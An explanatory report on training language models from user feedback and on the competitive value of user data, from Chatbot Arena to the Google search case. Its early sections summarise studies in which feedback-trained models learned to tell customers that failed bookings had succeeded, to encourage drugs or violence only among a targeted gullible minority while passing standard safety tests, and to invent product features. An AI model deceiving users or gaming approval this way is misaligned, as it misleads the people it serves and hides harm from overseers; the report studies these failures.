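Researchers had already shown that training on approval could produce worse behavior than flattery. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (late 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small Llama model that Meta had trained to be safe and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

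In one scenario, a customer asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the customer couldn't see. Customers tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether they should travel at all, which also avoided mentioning the error.

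In another scenario, users told the model that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. The researchers set up only 2% of these users to reward encouragement, and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. It identified them even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to notice. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing no users from that 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the behaviour either. The model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as before training.

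The experiment shows what this kind of training can do but doesn't measure how often it happens. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they concede that this feedback isn't typical of real people. They argue, however, that a small minority giving such feedback would be enough to have this effect. Their models were small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and are now old. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI made commitments meant to catch at least the more obvious forms of this behaviour.

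### What real people reward

Experiments with real people have since confirmed that users like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

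The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read one reply.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
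| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. After discussing their own conflict, they also rated their likelihood of returning to the sycophantic model 13% higher. Many called it objective or fair. Telling some participants in the imagined conflicts that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its effect on their opinions.

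Nobody could know who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so the live chats show only that the model changed people's opinions. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that it misled them, because voters had already judged those cases. The study also compared endorsement with criticism, but not with a neutral reply. Still, a developer who turned these ratings into preference pairs would often train a model to tell people they were right when others thought they were wrong.

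Ratings from a working product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A model flagged conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, pass moral judgment on their behalf or take over their personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

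The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got more thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values got far fewer, and users expressed regret in many of them. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then told Claude that the words weren't really theirs. So the ratings reflected only the harm that users had noticed.

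In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The comparison of ratings is observational. People choose which conversations to rate, and the data don't show how the same person would have rated a better answer.

### The arithmetic of thanked failures

Training can go wrong without flattery or deceit. Users who are merely polite, or who can't see that a task failed, are enough. Suppose a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and users thank it after a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures. Failures then make up this share of the thanked attempts:

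(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If users thank 90% of successes and 40% of failures, 100 attempts give these results:

| Model's success rate | Thanked successes | Thanked failures | Failures among thanked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 32 | 64% |
| 50% | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| 80% | 72 | 8 | 10% |

The users are equally polite in every row, and only the model's skill differs. For failures to make up only 10% of the answers users approve, they would have to thank the model that succeeds 20% of the time for just 2.5% of its failures.

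Collecting more conversations doesn't help, because the rate would still be 64% in ten million of them. Cursor's large batches average out random variation, but not a habit that most users share. This is a problem for the case for interactions, because feedback should be most valuable on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where the model often fails and users' thanks are therefore least reliable.

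Thanks have some training value in this example. Successes make up 36% of the thanked attempts but only 20% of all attempts, so a model that imitated the thanked ones could improve. But the improvement may soon stop. Suppose users thank 90% of the about 36 failures that look like successes and none of the 44 obvious ones, which still averages 40% across all 80 failures. Thanks would then help the model avoid only the obvious failures.

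After one round of perfect imitation, the model no longer fails in obvious ways. It succeeds 36% of the time and fails invisibly the other 64%. Users thank it for 90% of its attempts, up from 50%, so a company that tracked only approval would consider the training a great success. Further rounds change nothing, because users thank the model for invisible failures as often as for successes.

### Models that learn every night

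In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when such lessons accumulate. He gave small Qwen3 models 30 new tasks each simulated day. Every night, he trained an add-on to the model's weights on the attempts a judge had accepted, and the model started the next day with that add-on. He made 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year, and varied the judge.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a customer's request, searches and buys. Before training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 13 out of 100 on purchases it hadn't practised, mainly because it rarely bought anything. The table shows average scores after 14 days.

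| Who accepted the attempts | How the simulated user reacted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | Plainly | 14 |
| The shop's own score | Plainly | 63 |
| The model itself | Plainly | 27 |
| The model, after hearing the user | Plainly | 23 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plainly | 42 |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | Plainly | 40 |
| An improved version of that reader | As people do, often politely | 23 |

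When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 55 in a week and then lost most of that gain. Even after a full year, five runs in which the model also heard from the user averaged 5, with three at zero, while a run judged by the shop's score ended at 61. Scores also declined with four different designs for the add-on.

Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate model, the reader, which is given the request and the user's reaction but never the purchase. The learning model can't influence the reader, because the reader's weights stay fixed. With users who reacted plainly, at most seven accepted attempts per run were enough to raise the average score to 40.

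Polite users undid this by thanking the model even when it failed. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The reader gave this reaction its top score, so the model was trained on the failed attempt. In three of five runs, the model trained on attempts like this on the first night, and the runs fell to between 0 and 3 because it stopped buying things. The other two runs ended at 55 and 57.

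### Customers who couldn't see the result

The WebShop users at least knew what the model had bought. For his last experiment, Kongsilp used a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. One customer asked it to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly interpreted such thanks as sincere satisfaction, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed.

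Random selection would have produced about the same result. Before training, the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, passed 25% of the airline tests and 11% of the retail ones. After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, its success rate across all the tests fell from 23% to 4%.

How well users' thanks indicated success depended on the task. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline conversations, the rates were 6% after successes and 30% after failures. If a model succeeded 20% of the time, failures would make up 32% of the accepted retail conversations and 95% of the accepted airline ones. This is likely in part because some airline requests should be refused, and customers rarely thank an agent for refusing.

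Training on true outcomes didn't fully solve the problem either. When Kongsilp trained the larger model only on conversations that had actually succeeded, its overall success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those conversations came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often. It got slightly better at airline tasks and much worse at telecom tasks, which the training didn't include. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 13% and the 4% from training on reactions could be chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, where the model's success rate was 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on reactions.

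### Why one bad lesson mattered so much

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the runs judged by the shop's score, the correlation was −0.61.

Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. A model that has already collapsed produces only failures, so any further lessons will also come from failures. The first night is a fairer test because every run starts at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure on that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

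These models are tiny, and every user was simulated. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to finish a purchase, which a few examples can teach or unteach. One polite farewell would hardly affect Composer, which Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time. But size protects a model only against occasional mistakes, and most of the accepted lessons in the customer-service test were failures.

### Discarding unclear reactions

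Kongsilp's own remedy was a third reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and moving on to something else don't count, and the model learns nothing from them. On recorded reactions, this reader mistook 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints for approval, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

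The remedy mostly worked for two weeks. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached with the shop's own score, but the fifth collapsed after a single misread farewell. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. The model may have had too few lessons, since it was getting about two a day, compared with about 20 with the shop's score. But earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. He suggests limiting runs that use the shop's score to two lessons a day to see whether their gains fade too. If too few lessons are the cause, the problem is less of a concern for a company with millions of users.

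This remedy can't help when a user is clear and mistaken. The customer-service test used the same strict reader.

### Waiting for the outcome

Another remedy is to ask people to judge the advice after they have seen how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small Llama model that advised simulated shoppers. The model knew each product's real features, but the shoppers didn't. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the shopper needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 television would have been suitable scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

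When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. The model had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the researchers instead showed shoppers a simulated outcome of each purchase before asking for a rating, satisfaction and value rose together, and the model told shoppers when no television met the requirement. The researchers found similar benefits for restaurant and course advice, and in an online study with real people.

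The method works because the model that simulates the outcome doesn't rely on what the adviser told the shopper. A false promise can raise the shopper's hopes without changing the television's features. However, every product in these tests came with a complete list of its features, and no such list exists for a liability clause.

Some products can record real outcomes, as Cursor does when it checks whether code stays in a project. Kongsilp proposes learning from returns, cancellations and repeated requests, because people don't do these things to be polite, but he hasn't tested this. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight is also hard to assess, because the company gave no results with it.

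### Combining signals

A developer can also use other rewards to outweigh user approval, or filter the answers users approve of. The GPT-4o update shows the limits of using other rewards, since OpenAI was already combining several signals and chose the wrong balance.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment. It chose harmful answers about as often as random selection would have, so it offered no protection against them, although the raw thumbs ratings would suggest a worse result.

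Williams and colleagues tried two defences against manipulation. First, they added standard safety examples, which made up to 75% of the training data in some runs. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This filter often helped. It stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk customers out of booking, which the filter didn't catch.

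Verified outcomes are a more promising addition where they exist. However, Kongsilp's results suggest that a developer would also have to balance them across tasks to keep the model from specialising in what it already does well.

### Trusting users who can check

Kongsilp's main recommendation is to learn from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. He didn't test this rule directly. His shoppers could see the result and his customers couldn't, but the two experiments also used different tasks and simulated users. Liang and colleagues came closer to testing it by comparing raters who had seen an outcome with raters who hadn't, on the same task. The Claude ratings are also consistent with the rule, since users marked down the advice they had come to regret.

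The rule favours the part of Nadella's argument that concerns skilled employees. It would accept a lawyer's correction of a liability clause but not the café owner's thanks. To apply it, a developer has to know whether the user can judge the answer. The developer of a drafting tool sold only to law firms can assume that most users can check a clause. The developer of a general chatbot has to guess from the conversation, and people who can't judge an answer often sound as sure as those who can.

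## Can a rival do without the data?

A developer with few users still has to find out which of its model's answers are good. When a lawyer corrects a liability clause, the company that runs the model can learn about the injury exception and see that lawyers want help with this kind of drafting. A rival could learn about the exception from an AI judge or a hired solicitor, and guess that lawyers need such clauses. It would miss only the client's 150% cap, which a general model doesn't need. User data is hard to replace only where it is both useful for other people's requests and unavailable elsewhere.

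### Checks that need no judge

DeepSeek showed how far a model can improve without any judgments from users. For *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the company trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples beforehand. Its score with one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

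This model, R1-Zero, also mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, because almost none of the reward depended on how it wrote. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples and, near the end, a reward model for helpfulness. According to a longer account in *Nature* that September, this reward model learned from 66,000 preference pairs in which DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had picked the better answers. DeepSeek used it for only the last 400 steps, because longer training on it risked reward hacking.

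Developers have since extended mechanical checks from single problems to the work of agents. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025). Cursor also relied heavily on machine-generated tasks to bring Composer 2.5 close to the leading coding agents. Open-weight developers, most of which have far fewer users than OpenAI, stay within months of the leaders on public benchmarks.

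But a check covers only the requirements that somebody wrote into it. Code can pass every test and still duplicate a function the team already has, or solve a different problem from the one the programmer meant. When the programmer deletes that code, Cursor's record of surviving edits includes the decision, while a rival that relies on tests has no record of it.

### AI judges and written principles

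Developers can't check clarity, tact or safety mechanically, so they often use another model as the judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, then learned from the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. Crowdworkers preferred the result to models trained on people's judgments of harm. The model supplied roughly 183,000 comparisons, all about harm, while people still supplied about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness.

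*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) directly compared training on AI judgments with training on human judgments. Human raters preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to those of its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human judgments. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. An AI judge could therefore replace paid annotators almost completely on these tasks, but the experiment didn't include users who needed the summaries.

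AI judges are now routine. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, and Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's judge uses separate criteria for each prompt.

An AI judge can apply a standard only if somebody has written it down or the judge already knows it. A strong model checking whether a clause complies with English law would probably notice a missing injury exception, but it would have more trouble with an insurer's unwritten rule about which documents to trust. AI judges can also overlook a good correction, as they did in the experiments with revised answers.

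### Simulated users

An AI judge usually grades a single answer, whereas a simulated user can reply to it and continue the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users in training. The model writes a reply, a second model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out. The model can therefore be rewarded for asking a clarifying question that leads to a better document.

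The researchers then tested the trained model with 201 real people, who were 17.6% more satisfied than with the baseline and spent 10.4% less time on the task. *UserRL* found that an open-weight model could play the user well enough to replace GPT-4o, so simulation is also fairly cheap.

The SLIFT paper found that simulated users give clearer feedback than real ones, and Cursor trains on live use partly because people are hard to simulate. A developer can instruct a simulator to be vague, polite or impatient, as Kongsilp did with his grateful simulated shoppers. But the developer then needs to know how often real customers behave that way, and the best source is a log of their interactions.

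### Paid experts

Experts can supply professional judgment that no test captures, and a developer can order it for the tasks its model gets wrong. But experts don't always agree. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT chose the same answer only about 73% of the time, so a developer has to pay for several opinions or accept some noise.

Developers can make expert time go further by having experts write criteria and a model do the grading. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. *HealthBench* is a test, but developers can also use such criteria as rewards in training, so that each hour of a physician's time affects thousands of graded answers.

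A physician can grade a conversation with an invented patient, but there is no real outcome to show whether the advice worked. Hired experts may also lack knowledge of local practice. A solicitor knows English law but not what a particular insurer's claims department will accept, and the people who do know usually work for the insurer. A developer could try to hire them, but the insurer may regard that knowledge as its own.

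| What a user's reaction can reveal | Best substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer works | Mechanical check | Requirements nobody wrote into the check |
| Whether it is clear, polite and safe | AI judge | Standards the judge doesn't know |
| Whether it is professionally sound | Paid expert | What happened when somebody used it |
| Whether a long exchange goes well | Simulated user | Confused or changeable people |
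| Whether it suits this person or firm | None without their records | Nearly everything |
| What people ask for | Public logs, or guesses | New and confidential kinds of work |

Substitutes work best in the top row and worst in the bottom two. The bottom row is easy to underrate because most experiments with substitutes still start from real users' requests.

### Who gets Chatbot Arena's data

On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, some developers have received more of the public's requests than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from access rules. A company that served its own model saw every prompt visitors sent to that model, while a developer whose model ran on someone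 else's servers could request only 20% of that model's data.

To estimate how useful the data was, the researchers trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a control.

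| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a large effect for a change of training data alone. Going from none to 30% added 19.2 points, while going from 30% to 70% added only 7.2. A rival with modest access could therefore get much of the benefit. Singh and colleagues also note that a developer could use a small sample to generate similar artificial data.

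The data helped partly because visitors repeat prompts. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. A developer who has one month's prompts has therefore already seen part of the following month's test.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected that a gain on ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, is not a gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the leaderboard and felt disadvantaged by its rules, and they disclosed this. They consider their estimate a lower bound because they hardly tuned the training.

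The larger difficulty is deciding what the model learned. The model's MMLU score did not improve, so the researchers interpret the gain as specific to the Arena. The training also taught the model to imitate answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of visitors' questions from the value of those answers or of the votes. The experiment is good evidence that a developer needs some data from a product's users to do well with those users, but much weaker evidence that the users' judgments add general ability.

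### What clicks did for Google

Economists and courts have studied this question in web search for years. A search engine records which link a person clicks, how long they hover over it and how quickly they return to the results. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed them. Search engines use this implicit feedback to decide which pages to show the next person.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that user data improves search quality at every stage, and that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. In an analysis of 3.7 million different query phrases on desktop computers, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Google trains one ranking system, Navboost, on 13 months of user data. A rival would need more than 17 years to collect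 as much, according to a passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

These findings show that click data is useful and that Google has far more of it, but they don't show how much the same data would improve a rival's results. An engine that already has billions of clicks may gain little from billions more.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated this from Bing's own logs. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Popular terms may simply be easier to answer, so the researchers compared each term with itself over time and counted only the changes that came from a new top result. If n is the number of earlier searches, their fitted curve is roughly:

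click rate = 18.1% + 0.56% × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

The curve is almost logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in searches adds a similar amount. Going from one search to ten adds about 1.4 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2.0 but takes 9,000 more searches instead of nine.

Allcott et al. estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches. Other studies they cite found gains of the same order of magnitude. He et al. measured a gain of about 2 percentage points as the number of searches rose from 300 to 1,900, and Schaefer and Sapi measured 3 to 5 points as it rose from one to 5,000.

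Better results would also persuade few customers to switch. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks and secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for part of the group. The users who got the reversed results noticed that they were worse, but the effect on Bing's market share was too small to distinguish from chance. In the researchers' model, Google would still have 88.9% of American desktop searches, after rounding, if it shared its data. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would cut that share by about 15 points.

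The researchers call their data-sharing estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it extrapolates from new search terms to popular ones. Their estimate of how users respond to quality is also imprecise, but the effect of data sharing stayed small even when they assumed the largest response their evidence allowed. Three of the researchers once worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

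An average can also hide the rare searches, where data matters most. More than 38.7% of Bing's searches were for terms that people had entered fewer than 100 times in a year. Klein and colleagues (2025) studied Cliqz, a small German search engine. They found that with enough data its results could be about as good as Google's, and that the remaining difference in quality came from less popular searches. They confirmed this by varying the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed. A rival can therefore match a leader on common searches with fairly little data and still give worse results on rare ones.

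### Orders to share Google's data

Mehta's September 2025 remedies decision requires Google to share some of its web index and some user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Those competitors can include AI companies such as OpenAI, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Google objects that even if it won its appeal, it could never recover trade secrets it had already disclosed.

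As of May 2026, no competitor had received any data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) said sharing would likely start in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. The committee that will supervise the sharing was still hiring staff. Applicants will have to meet security standards, accept audits, show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that Mehta declined to pause the order in May because the sharing was still too far off to harm Google. Both sides have appealed parts of the case and asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

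The European Union has ordered broader sharing under its Digital Markets Act. The European Commission adopted detailed rules on July 16, 2026, and AI chatbots that offer search can benefit from them. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. Licensing begins in January 2027.

Privacy filters limit what the European records can contain. Rijo's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (2026) reports that a rival will get a record only where at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, device and language, and will get no searches with words that fewer than 50 people used. The filters are much milder than Google wanted, but they still remove some of the rare searches, which would help a small engine most but can also identify a person most easily.

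Google will also report its own costs and the effects of its filters. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, has asked who will check those figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, worries that data sharing under the American order may achieve little because Mehta narrowed the plaintiffs' proposals so much.

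### What a hundredfold lead is worth

A simple power law shows how returns can diminish and still leave the leader with a useful advantage. Suppose a model gets 20% of steps wrong after training on 10,000 conversations with usable feedback, and its error rate with n conversations is:

error rate = 20% × (n / 10,000)^(−0.2)

Each tenfold increase in data then multiplies the error rate by 0.63.

| Conversations | Error rate | Reduction from the last tenfold increase |
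|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20.0% | |
| 100,000 | 12.6% | 7.4 points |
| 1 million | 8.0% | 4.7 points |
| 10 million | 5.0% | 2.9 points |
| 100 million | 3.2% | 1.9 points |

A leader's model trained on 100 million conversations gets about 97 steps in 100 right, and a rival's trained on one million gets 92. Many people who ask a chatbot single questions wouldn't notice the difference. But on jobs that take an agent 20 steps, the leader's model finishes 53% without an error, and the rival's only 19%. So even when more data adds little accuracy per step, it can greatly increase the share of long jobs finished without an error.

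The rival could catch up without finding 99 million users. If substitutes for user data gave it the equivalent of ten million conversations, its model would finish about 36% of the jobs. Better pretraining could lower the whole curve for both companies. The leader's curve may also flatten sooner than the formula implies, because feedback can't remove errors that users don't notice.

The exponent here is invented. Jin, Peng and their colleagues found that data from more users helped, but on a far smaller scale. No chatbot company has published a curve for its own feedback. If the true exponent were 0.05, a hundredfold lead in data would reduce errors by only about a fifth.

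### Learning across users and within one user

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish two ways a company can learn from customers. Across-user learning combines many people's data to improve the product for everyone. Within-user learning uses one customer's history to improve the product for that customer. The lawyer's injury exception is useful for across-user learning, while the 150% cap is useful only within one client's work.

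Across-user learning gives the larger company a better product for everybody, including people who have never used it. New customers then have a reason to choose the leader, and their data extends its lead. The advantage weakens as the returns to additional data diminish. A rival can also reduce it by using substitute data, which only has to be similar to the leader's.

Learning from each user's own history doesn't help the leader win new customers. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time has no history with any company, so a small developer can tailor its chatbot to them as well as a large one can. After a year, the customer has a reason to stay, because a competitor would have to learn about them from scratch. Companies therefore have reason to compete hard for customers early, perhaps with low prices, and can compete less once they have them.

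The faster a product learns, the less this discourages customers from switching. In an earlier article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright gave the example of a smart thermostat, which needs only a few days to learn when its owner likes the house warm, so a rival's thermostat would soon catch up. Kleine Buening and colleagues found with a simulated user that a chatbot can learn a preference for short answers almost as quickly. Learning how a law firm negotiates with each of its clients would take much longer.

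The two kinds of learning can also reinforce each other. Schaefer and Sapi found that a search engine learned faster from additional searches for a term when it had longer histories of the people searching. A company with many long-standing customers may therefore have an advantage over one with only a large anonymous log or a small loyal following.

### From search engines to language models

Language models probably need less user data than search engines did, because they can apply what they learn to new requests. Google's own ranking systems have also come to need less. Mehta's remedies opinion describes RankEmbed, a model that is better than its predecessors at identifying what a query means. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models, and it gave better results, particularly for rare searches. Knowledge already in the model had replaced much of the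 click data. But RankEmbed still learned from search logs and human raters, and Mehta found in 2024 that generative AI had not yet removed the need for user data in search.

Products without Google's click data have also attracted search users. ITIF, a think tank that opposes the European sharing rules, cites a claim by OpenAI's finance chief that the company's share of search doubled from about 6% to 12% in six months. OpenAI has an interest in reporting growth, but the figure is consistent with the finding that more clicks improve the quality of traditional search only modestly.

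Search also differs from AI in ways that make user data more valuable than the search evidence suggests. Search users can only click on pages that already exist, whereas users who correct a model can supply words or know-how it would not have produced. AI customers may also care more about quality, because a failed half-day job by an agent can be expensive for a company, while a bad search result wastes a few seconds. A business that compares agents before it buys may well switch for an improvement that Bing's users would ignore.

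Chat requests are also longer and more varied than searches. On Bing, about three searches in five were for terms that people had entered at least 100 times in a year, so the engine could learn the best result for each one. Even on Chatbot Arena, where prompts are repetitive, few recurred word for word the next month. User feedback is therefore valuable to a chatbot mainly when the model can generalise from it, and a model that generalises well needs fewer examples. The leader's best protection is data from work that is too rare to appear in public logs, too dependent on local knowledge for hired experts to reproduce, and too hard to check automatically. Much of that work takes place in business accounts, where the leader often can't train on it either.

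## What user data is worth, and who should hold it

AI companies rarely pay cash for interaction data, but several have offered developers free or cheaper use of a model in return for it. Most of these offers cover API traffic, which the companies normally promise not to train on. Developers can therefore sell the right to train on it, and these offers are the closest thing to a market price for that right.

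### Free tokens and discounts

The table compares five offers. The terms come from OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*; Google's price list for its Gemini models; Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*; Apidog's *Free Credits* (2025), a copy of xAI's offer; and the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

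| Company | What the customer shares | What the customer gets | On offer in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API prompts and answers | Up to 1 million free tokens a day on large models and 10 million on small ones | Yes |
| Google | Everything sent through the free tier | Free use of some models, within limits | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Code sessions | 30% discount in 2025 | Yes, but apparently without the discount |
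| xAI | API requests | $150 a month in credits | Apparently not |
| OpenRouter | Prompts and answers | 1% off all model use | Yes |

OpenAI first planned to end its offer on April 30, 2025, according to its *Good News! Extended*, and now promises 30 days' notice before ending it. Only some organisations qualify, and those in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of the allowance.

In 2025, Anthropic offered organisations a 30% discount through its session-sharing programme until July 31. In its current description of the programme, Anthropic invites firms to help improve Claude and mentions no discount. Anthropic keeps shared sessions for up to two years, even if the firm leaves the programme.

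xAI's terms were stricter. A team had to spend $5 first, could never opt out again, and could not join from the EU or the UK. Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits* (2026), a price tracker, advises developers to treat the offer as ended unless their account still shows it. A June 2026 copy of xAI's billing instructions, kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), doesn't mention it either. The credits were a flat sum, so a team that sent a million tokens a month could have received $150 per million, and a team that sent a billion could have received 15 cents.

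### The implied price of a million tokens

Google's offer is the easiest to turn into a price, because it sells the same model with and without the data. A paying customer of Gemini 3.8 Flash pays $0.75 per million tokens of input and $3.75 per million tokens of output until the end of 2026, and Google doesn't use the content to improve its products. A customer on the free tier pays nothing, and Google may use the content. If three quarters of the tokens are input, the free customer saves:

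0.75 × $0.75 + 0.25 × $3.75 = $1.50 per million tokens

Someone who exchanges 10,000 tokens a day with the model, or roughly 7,500 words, would save about $5.50 a year.

This figure depends heavily on the price of the model. Google will double both rates on January 1, 2027, and the same traffic will then save the customer $3.00 per million tokens, although the data will be no more useful. The same mix of free tokens from OpenAI is worth $8.00 at the rates listed in its *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Those rates were a promotion guaranteed only until November 21, 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*. The mix was worth $11.25 at the earlier rates. OpenRouter's 1% discount on $1.50 of model use is worth 1.5 cents.

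None of these figures measures the user's share of the benefit, because the discount depends on how much text the user sends, not on how useful it is for training. The lawyer would save less than a thousandth of a cent for writing "You can't cap injury claims here", while someone who pasted in a 200-page contract for a summary would save far more, though the model might learn nothing from it. Part of the discount is also marketing, since a developer who builds a product on a free model may later pay for it.

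The saving may also go to someone other than the person who supplied the data. OpenAI's API customer is often a business whose own users typed the prompts, and those users may get nothing when the business receives free tokens. OpenAI requires the business to confirm that it has permission to share the prompts and asks it to leave out confidential material.

The prices also don't measure the harm that sharing data can cause. A trade secret can fit in a single sentence, and its owner may lose a great deal if it gets out. People with sensitive work also have the most reason to refuse these offers, so the prices reflect what the least worried customers accept. The $1.50 per million tokens that a hobbyist accepts for sharing code is a poor guide to what a law firm would charge for its drafts.

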